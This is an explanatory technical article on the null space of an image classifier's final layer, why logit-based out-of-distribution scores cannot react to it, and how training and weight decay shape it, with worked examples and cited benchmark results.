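# The null space of a classifier's final layer and the detection of out-of-distribution inputs

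## What part of a feature can a classifier's final layer not see?

The null space of a classifier's final layer is the set of directions in which the network's internal description of an input can change without changing any class score. Researchers study it mainly for out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, the task of flagging inputs that do not come from the distribution behind the training data. A classifier needs such a flag because it assigns every input to one of its classes, even when none of them fits. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a network that confidently classifies a picture of a crab as "clapping", although its training set contains nothing related to crabs.

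Most classifiers share a two-part build. An encoder, meaning every layer except the last, turns the input into a vector of $d$ numbers, the feature $h$. A final linear layer then turns the feature into $C$ scores, the logits, one for each class:

$$\text{logits} = Wh + b$$

The weight matrix $W$ has $C$ rows and $d$ columns, and the bias vector $b$ has $C$ entries. Each logit is the inner product of $h$ with one row of $W$, plus the corresponding entry of $b$. The network predicts the class with the largest logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. The encoder is complicated, but the final layer only multiplies $h$ by $W$ and adds $b$, so we can use linear algebra to work out exactly which part of $h$ it discards.

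### Scores, thresholds and how to grade a detector

An OOD detector gives each input a numerical score and compares it with a threshold. Papers differ on the sign of the score, but here a larger score means a more familiar input, so the detector rejects inputs that score below the threshold. Two simple scores are used as baselines almost everywhere. The maximum softmax probability is the probability of the predicted class, and the energy score is $\log \sum_c \exp(\text{logit}_c)$. Both are logit-based scores, meaning they depend only on the logits.

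Inputs from the training distribution are in-distribution (ID). A common choice of threshold is one that 95% of ID inputs pass. The FPR95 (false positive rate at 95% acceptance) is the share of OOD inputs that also pass that threshold, so lower is better. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) needs no threshold. It is the probability that the detector ranks a random OOD input as less familiar than a random ID input. An uninformative score would get an AUROC of 50% and an FPR95 of 95%.

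A score can do better than chance on AUROC but worse than chance on FPR95. Wang and colleagues tested the maximum softmax probability on BiT, a convolutional network trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet photographs. The OOD inputs came from a dataset whose makers had picked images to fool detectors. The AUROC was 57.12%, a little better than the 50% expected by chance, and the FPR95 was 96.85%, slightly worse than the 95% expected from accepting images at random.

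Some kinds of unfamiliar input are much harder to detect than others. *Perturbations in the Orthogonal Complement Subspace for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Huang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes far-OOD inputs as those whose features shift a lot, and near-OOD inputs as those whose meaning is new but whose features overlap with familiar ones. *Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks* (Cook, Zare and Gader, 2020) gives the example of a dog shown to a network that sorts species of cats. The dog is presumably near-OOD, while a photograph of gravel would be far-OOD for the same network. There is no sharp border between the two categories, and in practice whoever builds the benchmark decides where to draw it. For example, *Is Complex Training Necessary for Long-Tailed OOD Detection?* (Peng, Chen and Gu, 2026) uses ImageNet classes held out of training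 as its near-OOD set.

### Row space and null space

A direction $v$ is in the null space of $W$ if $Wv = 0$. Each entry of $Wv$ is the inner product of $v$ with one row of $W$, so $v$ is in the null space exactly when it is perpendicular to every row. The row space is the set of all weighted sums of the rows. The two subspaces are perpendicular and together span the $d$-dimensional feature space, so every feature splits in exactly one way into a row component and a null component.

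Two matrices carry out the split:

$$P_{\text{row}} = W^{+}W, \qquad P_{\text{null}} = I - W^{+}W, \qquad h = P_{\text{row}}h + P_{\text{null}}h$$

Here $W^{+}$ is the Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse, the usual substitute for an inverse when a matrix has none. One of its defining properties is $WW^{+}W = W$, and from this it follows that $WP_{\text{null}} = W - WW^{+}W = 0$. The null component therefore adds nothing to the logits, and any score computed from them is blind to it. The matrix $W^{+}W$ is also symmetric and equal to its own square, which makes it an orthogonal projector. The two components meet at a right angle, and Pythagoras' theorem applies to their lengths:

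$$\|h\|^2 = \|P_{\text{row}}h\|^2 + \|P_{\text{null}}h\|^2$$

For example, suppose a final layer has three-dimensional features, two classes, no bias, and a weight matrix $W$ with rows $(1, 0, 1)$ and $(0, 1, 1)$. The null space is the line through $(1, 1, -1)$, since that vector is perpendicular to both rows. The feature $h = (3, 2, 2)$ splits into the row component $(2, 1, 3)$ and the null component $(1, 1, -1)$. Both $h$ and its row component give the logits $(5, 4)$. The squared lengths of the two components, 14 and 3, add up to 17, the squared length of $h$.

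When the rows of $W$ are linearly independent, the projector is $P_{\text{row}} = W^{\top}(WW^{\top})^{-1}W$, the form Cook and colleagues use. Peng and colleagues replace the inverse with a pseudoinverse, so the formula also works when the rows are dependent. The squared length of the null component is the squared length of $h$ minus that of the row component, so it can be found without computing the null space. Measuring the row component takes only an orthonormal basis of the row space, which Cook and colleagues build with a QR decomposition.

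Wang and colleagues account for the bias $b$ by moving the origin of feature space to the point $o = -W^{+}b$. The logits are then $W(h - o)$, which is exact when the rows of $W$ are linearly independent. Because $o$ lies in the row space, the move leaves every null component unchanged. It does change the row component, and therefore any ratio between the lengths of the two components.

Some papers use "column space" for what is called the row space here. Wang and colleagues do so because they write the weight matrix transposed, with one column per class. Cook and colleagues also say "column space", although their matrix has one row per output and their formula projects onto the row space.

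### How many directions drop out

The rank of $W$ is the number of its linearly independent rows, which cannot exceed $C$ or $d$. By the rank–nullity theorem, the null space has $d - \text{rank}(W)$ dimensions, which is at least $d - C$. Isaac-Medina, Che and colleagues (2024) therefore conclude in *FEVER-OOD* that a null space must exist whenever a network has more features than classes. The size of the null space varies widely across four common image classifiers. The two ResNets are convolutional networks, Swin-B and ViT-B/16 are transformers, and CIFAR-10 is a set of small images in ten classes.

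| Network and training data | Features $d$ | Classes $C$ | Null-space dimensions | Share of $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 512 | 10 | 502 | 98% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 2,048 | 1,000 | 1,048 | 51% |
| Swin-B, ImageNet | 1,024 | 1,000 | 24 | 2% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 768 | 1,000 | none in general | 0% |

The counts assume that $W$ has the highest rank its shape allows. In the first three networks, the null space would be larger if the rows of $W$ were linearly dependent.

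In the most extreme case, ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the logits depend on only ten directions in the feature space, and changes along the other 502 have no effect. With 100 classes, the same encoder would have 412 such directions. ViT-B/16 is the opposite case because it has more logits than feature dimensions. $Wv = 0$ then gives 1,000 equations in 768 unknowns, and only the zero vector satisfies them unless the columns of $W$ are dependent. If the columns are independent, the whole feature can be recovered from the logits. Some directions may still change the logits very little, and whether those should count as hidden is a separate question.

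These figures are counts of directions. How much of a feature's length lies along those directions depends on the encoder and the input, so it cannot be determined from the shape of $W$ alone.

### Three things that papers call a null space

Papers on out-of-distribution inputs use the term "null space" for at least three different subspaces. The shared name makes them easy to group together, and *Quantifying Overfitting* (Rezaei and Sabokrou, 2023) reviews work on all three under one heading.

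The null space of $W$ depends only on the trained weights, so anyone who has the final layer can compute it without training images.

A different subspace comes from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of training features varies most. Wang and colleagues keep the top $D$ of these as a "principal space" and measure how much of a feature lies outside it, in what is called the principal-subspace residual. The residual space depends on the training data rather than on $W$, and its size is a choice. Wang and colleagues set $D$ to 1,000 for BiT and to 512 for ViT-B/16. The difference from the null space is clearest in ViT-B/16, where the residual has $768 - 512 = 256$ dimensions even though the final layer in general has no null space. Calling these directions "null" is also a little inaccurate, because training features usually do vary slightly along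 them.

Wang and colleagues distinguish the null space of $W$ from the leftover PCA directions and discuss a score for each. Later papers are less careful. *NECO* (Ben Ammar, Belkhir and colleagues, 2023) calls the leftover PCA directions a null space and writes the residual score with the symbol for the null component of $W$. *CORE* (Yang, Kim and Bahk, 2026) incorrectly states that Wang and colleagues' method projects features onto the classifier's null space. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) uses the phrase "null space of ID data", which at least makes clear that the data define the space.

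The null space of $W$ and the low-variance subspace found by PCA can differ, even though both are supposed to hold what the classifier doesn't use. Suppose that training images vary a great deal in lighting, that the encoder records the lighting, and that no class depends on it. The lighting direction may then lie in the null space of $W$ even though PCA ranks it near the top. Conversely, $W$ may respond strongly to a direction along which the training features hardly vary. Measurements partly support the first possibility. Peng and colleagues studied classifiers trained on versions of CIFAR in which some classes have very few examples. They found that features of the same class scatter within the null space of $W$, often more for the rare classes than for the common ones.

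The oldest of the three usages belongs to a method from before deep networks took over. Bodesheim, Freytag and colleagues (2013), in *Kernel Null Space Methods for Novelty Detection*, start from the within-class scatter matrix $S_w$, which records how training samples spread around the mean of their own class. They look for directions $\varphi$ with

$$\varphi^{\top}S_w\varphi = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \varphi^{\top}S_b\varphi > 0$$

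where $S_b$ is the between-class scatter, the spread of the class means. Along such a direction all samples of a class land on the same value, while different classes can still land apart. If there are no more samples than dimensions and the samples are linearly independent, exactly $C - 1$ such directions exist. (For larger training sets the method first maps the data into a much higher-dimensional space by means of a kernel function.) Projection onto the $C - 1$ directions turns each training class into a single point, and the novelty of a new input is its distance to the nearest of those points. The role of the subspace is close to the opposite of the one that the null space of $W$ plays. Bodesheim and colleagues keep these directions because they separate the classes, whereas the null space of $W$ consists of directions that have no effect on class scores.

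From here on, "null space" alone means the null space of $W$, and "principal-subspace residual" means the part of a feature that PCA leaves out.

### Neural collapse

The subspaces line up in one idealised situation. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained classifiers of three network types on seven image datasets, continued after the training error had reached zero, and observed a pattern they named neural collapse. The features of each class shrink towards their class mean. The class means, measured from the overall mean, approach equal lengths and the widest equal angles possible for $C$ vectors (the cosine between any two tends to $-1/(C-1)$). The rows of $W$ line up with these class means, up to a common scale, and the network comes to choose the class with the nearest mean. According to *Trojan Cleansing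 with Neural Collapse* (2024), the process is gradual and begins before the training error reaches zero. Neural collapse is unrelated to "model collapse", the decay of generative models trained on their own output.

The centred class means sum to zero, so under complete collapse the rows of $W$ would too, and the rank of $W$ would drop to $C - 1$. The null space would gain one dimension, bringing it to 503 for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. All variation among training features would lie in the row space. If PCA on the centred features kept $C - 1$ components, the discarded components would span exactly the null space of $W$, and the directions of Bodesheim and colleagues would span exactly the row space.

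Neural collapse describes only the limit that training features approach. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that the features of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 do not collapse on test images, so even in-distribution inputs may have a nonzero component in the null space.

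## Why can scores computed from logits not react to that part?

A logit-based score comes after the final layer has removed the null component, and no later step can bring it back.

### The invariance proof

Let $\delta$ be any vector in the null space of $W$, so that $W\delta = 0$. Adding $\delta$ to a feature $h$ gives

$$W(h + \delta) + b = Wh + W\delta + b = Wh + b$$

$h + \delta$ and $h$ have the same logits, so any score computed only from the logits is the same for both. Such scores include the maximum softmax probability, the largest logit, the energy score and the entropy of the class probabilities, which measures how evenly they spread over the classes. They also include GEN, an entropy-like score over the most probable classes, which *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2026) lists next to energy. Combining several of these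 scores doesn't help, and even a second neural network trained to detect unfamiliar inputs couldn't detect $\delta$ if its only input were the logits.

The length of $\delta$ does not matter. Cook and colleagues state the result for every positive multiple of a null-space vector, and it also holds for negative multiples. Isaac-Medina and colleagues call this insensitivity a vulnerability of the energy score, but the proof applies to any score computed from the logits alone.

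Conversely, if two features $h$ and $h'$ have the same logits, then $W(h - h') = 0$, so their difference lies in the null space. The set of all features with the same logits as $h$ is therefore the null space shifted by $h$.

Suppose, for example, that $W$ has the rows $(1, 0, 0)$ and $(0, 1, 0)$, and that $b = 0$. The null space is then the third axis. If a familiar input has the feature $(4, 1, 0.5)$ and an unfamiliar input has $(4, 1, 3)$, both have the logits $(4, 1)$. Both therefore have the same top probability, $e^4/(e^4 + e^1) = 0.953$, and the same energy, $\log(e^4 + e^1) = 4.049$. No threshold on a score computed from the logits can separate the two inputs, even though the third entry is six times as large for the unfamiliar one.

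### The softmax-invariant direction

The maximum softmax probability has a slightly larger blind spot than the energy score. Add $2 \cdot (1, 1, 0)$ to the familiar feature, which becomes $(6, 3, 0.5)$ and has the logits $(6, 3)$. Both logits have risen by 2. In general, raising every logit $\ell_i$ by the same amount $\alpha$ has these effects:

$$\frac{e^{\ell_i + \alpha}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j + \alpha}} = \frac{e^{\ell_i}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}}, \qquad \log \sum_j e^{\ell_j + \alpha} = \alpha + \log \sum_j e^{\ell_j}$$

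The factor $e^{\alpha}$ cancels in the probabilities but not in the energy. The top probability therefore stays at 0.953 and the entropy does not change, while the largest logit and the energy both rise by exactly 2, bringing the energy to 6.049.

*Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zöngür, Hesse and Roth, 2025) calls such a direction softmax-invariant and computes it as $p = W^{+}\mathbf{1}$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is the vector of $C$ ones. In the example, $p = (1, 1, 0)$. It is not in the null space, because $Wp = \mathbf{1}$.

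The equation $Wp = \mathbf{1}$ holds whenever the rows of $W$ are linearly independent, but it fails under complete neural collapse. The rows then sum to zero, so the entries of $Wh$ sum to zero for every feature $h$ and can't all increase together. The formula for $p$ gives $p = 0$ in this case, but the null space has one more dimension, so the softmax probabilities still ignore $d - C + 1$ dimensions.

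Zöngür and colleagues report that in many trained networks, of the directions to which $W$ responds at all, the one with the weakest response lines up almost perfectly with $p$. They attribute this to the usual training loss, which depends only on the class probabilities, so a change along $p$ does not affect it. This suggests that the energy score's extra sensitivity may matter little in practice, since a feature would have to move a long way along $p$ to change the logits much.

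Strictly, the softmax function discards only the shift common to all the logits. Wang and colleagues describe the lost information as the norm of the logits, but the norm does affect the softmax output. Doubling the logits $(4, 1)$ to $(8, 2)$ doubles their norm and raises the top probability from 0.953 to 0.998.

### Scores that escape the proof

Some popular detectors finish by computing energy or a softmax probability, as logit-based scores do, but alter the feature before the final layer, so the logits they use are no longer $Wh + b$.

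*ReAct* (Sun, Guo and Li, 2021) is the simplest case. It replaces every feature entry above a fixed limit $c$ with $c$, and then applies $W$ as usual. For a single output with weights $w = (1, 1)$, the features $(2, 2)$ and $(4, 0)$ both give the logit 4, because their difference, $(2, -2)$, is perpendicular to $w$. With $c = 3$, ReAct leaves the first feature unchanged and turns the second into $(3, 0)$. The logits are now 4 and 3, so a score computed from them can differ between the two features.

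The leak occurs because clipping acts on each coordinate separately, whereas the null direction $(1, -1)$ mixes two coordinates. In the earlier three-dimensional example, the null space is a coordinate axis, so nothing leaks. Clipping at 3 produces $(3, 1, 0.5)$ and $(3, 1, 3)$, which have the same logits. The null space of a trained $W$ is unlikely to align with the axes in this way.

ASH, introduced by Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues (2022) in *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, computes a threshold for each input, a chosen percentile of the feature's entries, and sets all entries below it to zero. ASH-P does only this, while ASH-B also gives all surviving entries the same value, and ASH-S multiplies them by a common factor. SCALE, introduced by Xu, Chen and colleagues (2023) in *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement*,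 keeps the factor from ASH-S but drops the pruning. It multiplies the whole feature by $e^r$, where $r$ is the sum of all entries divided by the sum of those above the percentile. In SCALE, $W$ still removes the null component, which therefore affects the logits only through $r$.

GradNorm has yet another route. Huang, Geng and Li (2021), in *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, measure how far the class probabilities $q$ are from the uniform distribution $u$, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. They then take the gradient of that divergence with respect to the network's weights. For the final layer the gradient is the matrix $(q - u)h^{\top}$, and the sum of its absolute entries splits into two factors:

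$$\text{GradNorm}(h) = \|h\|_1 \cdot \|q - u\|_1$$

The first factor is the sum of the absolute values of the feature's entries, so it depends on the entire feature, including its component in the null space. The second factor depends only on the logits.

The table shows these scores for the two features from the first example. ReAct clips at 3, and ASH-P and SCALE set their percentile threshold at the median entry. A larger value means a more familiar input in every row except entropy.

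| Score | Familiar, $(4, 1, 0.5)$ | Unfamiliar, $(4, 1, 3)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.953 | 0.953 |
| Largest logit | 4 | 4 |
| Entropy | 0.191 | 0.191 |
| Energy | 4.049 | 4.049 |
| Energy after ReAct | 3.127 | 3.127 |
| Energy after ASH-P | 4.049 | 4.018 |
| Energy after SCALE | 15.82 | 29.56 |
| GradNorm | 4.98 | 7.24 |

ASH-P ranks the two features correctly, but only by a small margin. The large third entry raises the median from 1 to 3, so the second entry falls below the median and is set to zero. SCALE and GradNorm also react to the third entry, but they give the unfamiliar input the higher familiarity score. So a score that the proof doesn't cover can react to the null component and still rank inputs wrongly. A longer null component always raises GradNorm's familiarity score, which is the wrong direction if unfamiliar inputs have the larger null components.

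DICE, another method in Guglielmo and Masana's comparison, edits the weights instead of the feature. It sets all but the most influential entries of $W$ to zero. With $w = (1, 1)$, the features $(2, 2)$ and $(4, 0)$ both have output 4, but dropping the second weight changes the outputs to 2 and 4. The edited matrix still has $C$ rows, however, so it has its own null space of at least $d - C$ dimensions, and the logits do not react to changes in the feature within that space.

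Some of these edits substantially improve detection on real networks. In tests by Sun and colleagues on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, clipping at $c = 1$ raised the energy score's average AUROC over four OOD datasets from 86.17% to 92.95%. Djurisic and colleagues reached 95.12% with ASH-S on the same network and datasets. Clipping and pruning also change the row component, so these gains can't be attributed to the null component. According to Sun and colleagues, clipping helps because unfamiliar images produce very high values in a few feature entries, which inflate the logits.

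The gains also depend heavily on the network. When Guglielmo and Masana ran the methods on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, plain energy had an AUROC of 90.00%, compared with 85.18% for SCALE and 82.90% for ASH-S. On ConvNeXt-B, a more recent convolutional network, ASH-S had an AUROC of 26.86%, far below chance. ConvNeXt features can have negative entries, so the sums that make up $r$ may nearly cancel or turn negative, which makes the scaling factor meaningless.

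Zöngür and colleagues regard the leak as interference. They consider it undesirable that pruning can remove different entries from two features with identical outputs, so before shaping the feature, their method removes the directions that the classifier hardly uses.

ODIN, an older detector, changes the input image. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, combine two steps. First they divide the logits by a temperature $T$, often 1,000, before applying softmax. This step alone would leave the score blind. They then nudge every pixel by a small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the top probability $S$:

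$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon \, \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x \log S(x; T)\right)$$

ODIN's score is the top probability of the altered image $\tilde{x}$. By the chain rule, the gradient used to alter the image contains the encoder's Jacobian at $x$, the matrix that describes how the feature responds to small changes of the pixels. Two images with identical logits generally have different Jacobians, so they are altered differently and their features respond differently. Their logits can then differ after the alteration. The proof therefore does not apply to ODIN, even though ODIN does not measure the null component.

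With both steps, a DenseNet (another convolutional network) trained on CIFAR-10 accepted 4.3% of cropped TinyImageNet pictures at the usual threshold, compared with 34.7% when using the maximum softmax probability. However, Liang and colleagues tuned $T$ and $\varepsilon$ on 1,000 held-out images from each OOD dataset. In the ImageNet comparison by Sun and colleagues, ODIN's average AUROC was 85.41%, slightly below that of plain energy.

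### Inputs that change only the null component

The proof is about vectors in feature space, but a detector only receives features computed from inputs. The scores' failure to react to the null component therefore matters only if there are pairs of inputs whose features differ only in that component.

Cook and colleagues illustrate the idea with an image, a noise pattern from a null space, and the sum of the two, which looks heavily corrupted. According to the caption, the network cannot distinguish the sum from the original image. They don't name the network or the layer used for this figure, and they give no measurements. Wang and colleagues later wrote that the features in this demonstration differ only within the null space of the final layer, but the figure does not establish that.

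Whether noise changes the feature $h$ depends on which layer's null space it comes from. If a network's first layer is a plain matrix with fewer outputs than inputs, it is easy to alter an image without changing the logits by adding noise from that matrix's null space. The first layer maps the noise to zero, so every later layer receives the same input as it would for the clean image. The feature $h$, including its null component, is therefore also unchanged, and a detector that uses $h$ can't detect the noise either.

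Cook and colleagues also argue that the result extends to deeper layers. They conclude that if the first layers map an input $z$ into the null space of the next weight matrix, then adding $z$ to any legitimate input $x$ leaves the output unchanged. This requires the first layers to be additive, so that the feature of $x + z$ is the feature of $x$ plus the feature of $z$. Nonlinear layers are generally not additive. For example, suppose an encoder maps a number $x$ to the feature $(x, \max(0, x - 1))$, and the final layer outputs only the second entry. The input 1 has the feature $(1, 0)$, which lies in the null space. But adding 1 to the input 1 gives 2, whose feature is $(2, 1)$, so the output rises from 0 to 1.

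Better evidence comes from *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018), which presents an image classifier that is invertible up to its last step. The encoder turns an image into a vector with as many entries as the image has, and its inverse recovers the image exactly. The classifier uses $C$ entries of this vector as its logits and ignores the rest. In the notation used here, $W$ selects those $C$ entries, as in the three-dimensional example, and the ignored entries are the null component.

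This design makes it possible to build the required inputs directly. Jacobsen and colleagues combined the logits of one image with the ignored coordinates of another and ran the encoder backwards. The resulting picture looks like the second image but has exactly the logits of the first, so all 1,000 ImageNet probabilities are identical. The same thing happened with MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. An energy or softmax score is therefore the same for such a picture and the image that supplied the logits, even though a person would say the two show different things.

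The ignored coordinates also contain a lot of information about the classes. Jacobsen and colleagues trained a separate classifier on those coordinates alone, and it misread 0.34% of the MNIST test digits, compared with 0.39% for the original classifier using its logits. Their network also reached 100% accuracy on a synthetic task with two classes of points, on spheres of radius 1 and 10 in 100 dimensions, but they could still move any point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the prediction.

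Their ImageNet network was a reasonable classifier, with a top-1 error of 29.50% compared with 30.43% for a ResNet-18. Unlike an ordinary encoder, which discards much of the image before the final layer, the invertible network preserves all of it, so its null component has to hold everything that the logits leave out. A ResNet-50 has 1,048 null-space dimensions that could store such information, but it may already have discarded the information in earlier layers.

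Jacobsen and colleagues also tested an ordinary network, a pretrained ResNet-152. They adjusted the pixels of one image over 3,000 gradient steps, with no limit on how far the pixels could move, until its logits nearly matched those of another image. They again found images of different things with almost the same logits. By the converse of the proof, the features of such a pair can differ noticeably only in the null space or along directions to which $W$ responds very weakly. But the features might also hardly differ at all, because an ordinary encoder can map very different images to the same feature. The experiment therefore confirms that logits can stay nearly the same when an image's content changes, but it does not show whether the null component would have changed.

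### Which features an encoder can produce

In the invertible network, every vector is the feature of some input. With other encoders, there may be no image with feature $h + \delta$, even if $h$ is the feature of an ordinary image.

If the encoder's Jacobian has rank $d$ at an image, nearby images can produce every sufficiently small change of the feature, including changes confined to the null space. If the rank is lower, nearby images may be unable to change the feature in some directions.

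Some networks compute their features with a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. This further restricts large changes, because no entry of such a feature can be negative, as Sun and colleagues note. In the three-dimensional example, the third entry of $(4, 1, 0.5)$ can grow without limit but can fall by at most 0.5.

When the null direction has entries of both signs, the limit applies at both ends. Earlier, a matrix with rows $(1, 0, 1)$ and $(0, 1, 1)$ had the null direction $(1, 1, -1)$, and the feature $(3, 2, 2)$ gave the logits $(5, 4)$. The non-negative features with those logits run from $(1, 0, 4)$ to $(5, 4, 0)$ and no further. The same holds whenever some weighted sum of the rows, $a = W^{\top}y$, has only positive entries. The logits fix the value of $Wh$, and therefore also the value of

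$$a \cdot h = y^{\top}Wh$$

If no entry of $h$ is negative, then no entry can exceed this value divided by the smallest entry of $a$. This bound also limits the null component of $h$, so Cook and colleagues' remark that an outlier's null component can be infinitely large does not apply to the features of such a network, although it holds for arbitrary vectors.

Many current networks have no such restriction. Guglielmo and Masana list ten of the most accurate ImageNet models, and in eight of them the features can have negative entries.

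### Blind scores can still work

The proof covers only changes that lie entirely within the null space. An unfamiliar image's feature usually differs from familiar ones in the row component as well, which changes the logits, so a score computed from them can react. Jacobsen and colleagues had to construct their matching pairs deliberately, so the pairs don't show how often an ordinary photograph comes close to being part of one.

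The energy score can fail badly for reasons unrelated to the null space. In Guglielmo and Masana's tests on ImageNet, its AUROC was 72.35% on ViT-B/16, which in general has no null space, and 84.03% on ResNet-50, which has a large one. If the size of the null space were the main problem, the score should have done worse on ResNet-50. The two networks differ in many other respects, so this isn't evidence that a large null space is harmless.

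Peng and colleagues prove the invariance but caution against concluding from it that logit-based scores are weak. They compared energy with a distance score that uses the whole feature, on networks trained on a version of CIFAR-10 with rare classes. On a network trained with the PATT method, without auxiliary outliers, energy had an AUROC of 90.17% and the distance score 86.78%. On one trained with the DARL method, energy had 77.20% and the distance score 88.72%.

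## Why would unfamiliar inputs put more of their energy there?

Some papers claim that OOD features lie in the null space to an unusual degree. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration*, for example, assumes that they "predominantly occupy the null space of ID data", meaning the low-variance directions that PCA finds. It cites Wang and colleagues and Ben Ammar and colleagues in support. The invariance proof can't be used to test this claim, because it holds wherever the features lie. The argument for the claim depends on what training does to the features and to $W$.

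"Energy" in this claim means squared length and has nothing to do with the energy score. The row and null components divide the energy of the whole feature between them, in these shares:

$$\text{row share} = \frac{\|P_{\text{row}}h\|^2}{\|h\|^2}, \qquad \text{null share} = 1 - \text{row share}$$

### What the training loss acts on

The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Let $p$ be the vector of class probabilities, and let $y$ have a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The gradient of the loss with respect to the logits is $p - y$, and the chain rule gives the gradient with respect to the feature:

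$$\nabla_h L = W^{\top}(p - y) = \sum_c (p_c - y_c)\, w_c$$

Here $w_c$ is the row of $W$ for class $c$. The gradient is a weighted sum of these rows, so it lies in the row space. A step in the opposite direction moves the feature towards the row of the correct class and away from the other rows. In the earlier example, where $W$ selects the first two of three entries, an image of the first class with feature $(4, 1, 0.5)$ has the gradient $(-0.047, 0.047, 0)$. The last component is zero because the loss does not depend on the feature's third entry.

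One possible explanation is that training never pulled unfamiliar features towards the rows, so they stay out of the row space. *Out-of-distribution detection based on subspace projection of high-dimensional features* (2024) makes this argument about a fully connected layer that follows the last convolutional layer. It argues that because the network has seen no OOD data, it tends not to project such data into the subspace that the layer's weights span. Zöngür and colleagues instead expect an encoder that has learned to align features with the class directions to do the same to unfamiliar images, which makes the two kinds of image hard to tell apart in the row space. The gradient formula describes only training images, so we can't use it to tell which view is right.

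This explanation is also incomplete for familiar inputs. Training lengthens the row-space components of their features, which lowers the share of their energy in the null space, but nothing in the formula shortens their null-space components.

### Do null directions keep their random start?

Zöngür and colleagues conclude that the network's behaviour in the null space stays as it was at random initialisation, because the gradient vanishes there. The null component would then resemble the output of an untrained network. That could be useful, since features from random networks are known to support difficult classification tasks. They do not test this conclusion directly, for example by comparing null components before and after training.

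Taken literally, it fails for most networks. Training changes the encoder's parameters $\theta$, and all features depend on the same parameters. If $J(x)$ is the matrix of derivatives of the feature of $x$ with respect to $\theta$, then one training step on image $x$ with learning rate $\eta$ changes the feature of another image $x'$ by approximately

$$\Delta h(x') \approx -\eta\, J(x')J(x)^{\top}\, W^{\top}(p - y)$$

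The vector $W^{\top}(p - y)$ lies in the row space, but multiplying it by the matrix in front can give it a component in the null space. For example, suppose an encoder has a single parameter $\theta$ and produces the feature $(\theta x, \theta x)$. Suppose also that the final layer uses only the first entry. Every training step that changes the first entry changes the second by the same amount.

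The claim nearly holds for one design, in which the encoder ends in a plain matrix $A$, so that $h = Az$. The gradient with respect to $A$ is then $W^{\top}(p - y)z^{\top}$. If $W$ is fixed, gradient steps don't change $P_{\text{null}}A$, so the null component remains a fixed random projection of $z$. But $z$ comes from trained layers, so the null component is still a random mixture of trained features. The result no longer holds if a ReLU follows $A$.

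The null space also moves during training. The gradient with respect to $W$ is $(p - y)h^{\top}$, so each step adds a multiple of the whole feature, including its null component, to the rows. In the three-dimensional example, one step with a learning rate of 1 changes the rows to $(1.190, 0.047, 0.024)$ and $(-0.190, 0.953, -0.024)$. The third axis is no longer null, and the new null direction, $(-0.021, 0.021, 1)$, is tilted about 1.7 degrees from that axis. A direction that doesn't affect the classifier's output early in training can therefore become useful for classification later.

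These movements get smaller as $p$ approaches $y$, so the null space can settle late in training. By then, the null component has usually moved far from its random start. I would drop the unnecessary word "random" from the argument, but the argument does need to explain why familiar features would have less of their energy in the final null space than unfamiliar ones.

### What weight decay does to unused directions

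Weight decay supplies part of that reason. It adds $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|W\|^2$ to the average loss, where $\|W\|^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $W$ and $\lambda$ is a small constant. At a stationary point the total gradient is zero, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(p - y)h^{\top}\right] + \lambda W = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad W = \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}\left[(y - p)h^{\top}\right]$$

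where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training set. Each row of $W$ is a weighted sum of training features, with positive weights for images of its own class and negative weights for the rest. If a direction $v$ is orthogonal to every training feature, then $h^{\top}v = 0$ throughout the average, so $Wv = 0$. Any part of an unfamiliar feature that extends in a direction no training image uses therefore falls entirely in the null space.

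Ordinary training can get close enough to a stationary point for this to matter. While a direction $v$ remains unused, the loss gradient does not change $Wv$. Only weight decay shrinks it, multiplying it by $1 - \eta\lambda$ at each step of plain gradient descent. Ben Ammar and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs with $\lambda = 0.0005$, a learning rate that fell from 0.1, and momentum of 0.9. By a rough calculation, those settings shrink $Wv$ to a few billionths of its initial size.

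The same equation explains why Zöngür and colleagues found that $W$ responds only weakly to the softmax-invariant direction in trained networks. The entries of $y - p$ sum to zero, so the rows of $W$ also sum to zero at a stationary point, even without neural collapse. Near that point, their sum is small.

Few directions are completely unused, though, because a training set usually contains many more images than the feature has dimensions. For a rarely used direction of unit length, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives only a bound:

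$$|w_c \cdot v| \le \frac{1}{\lambda}\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\left[(y_c - p_c)^2\right]}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\left[(h \cdot v)^2\right]}$$

With $\lambda = 0.0005$, the factor $1/\lambda$ is 2,000. The bound is therefore weak unless the network's errors are tiny or the training features have hardly any energy along $v$.

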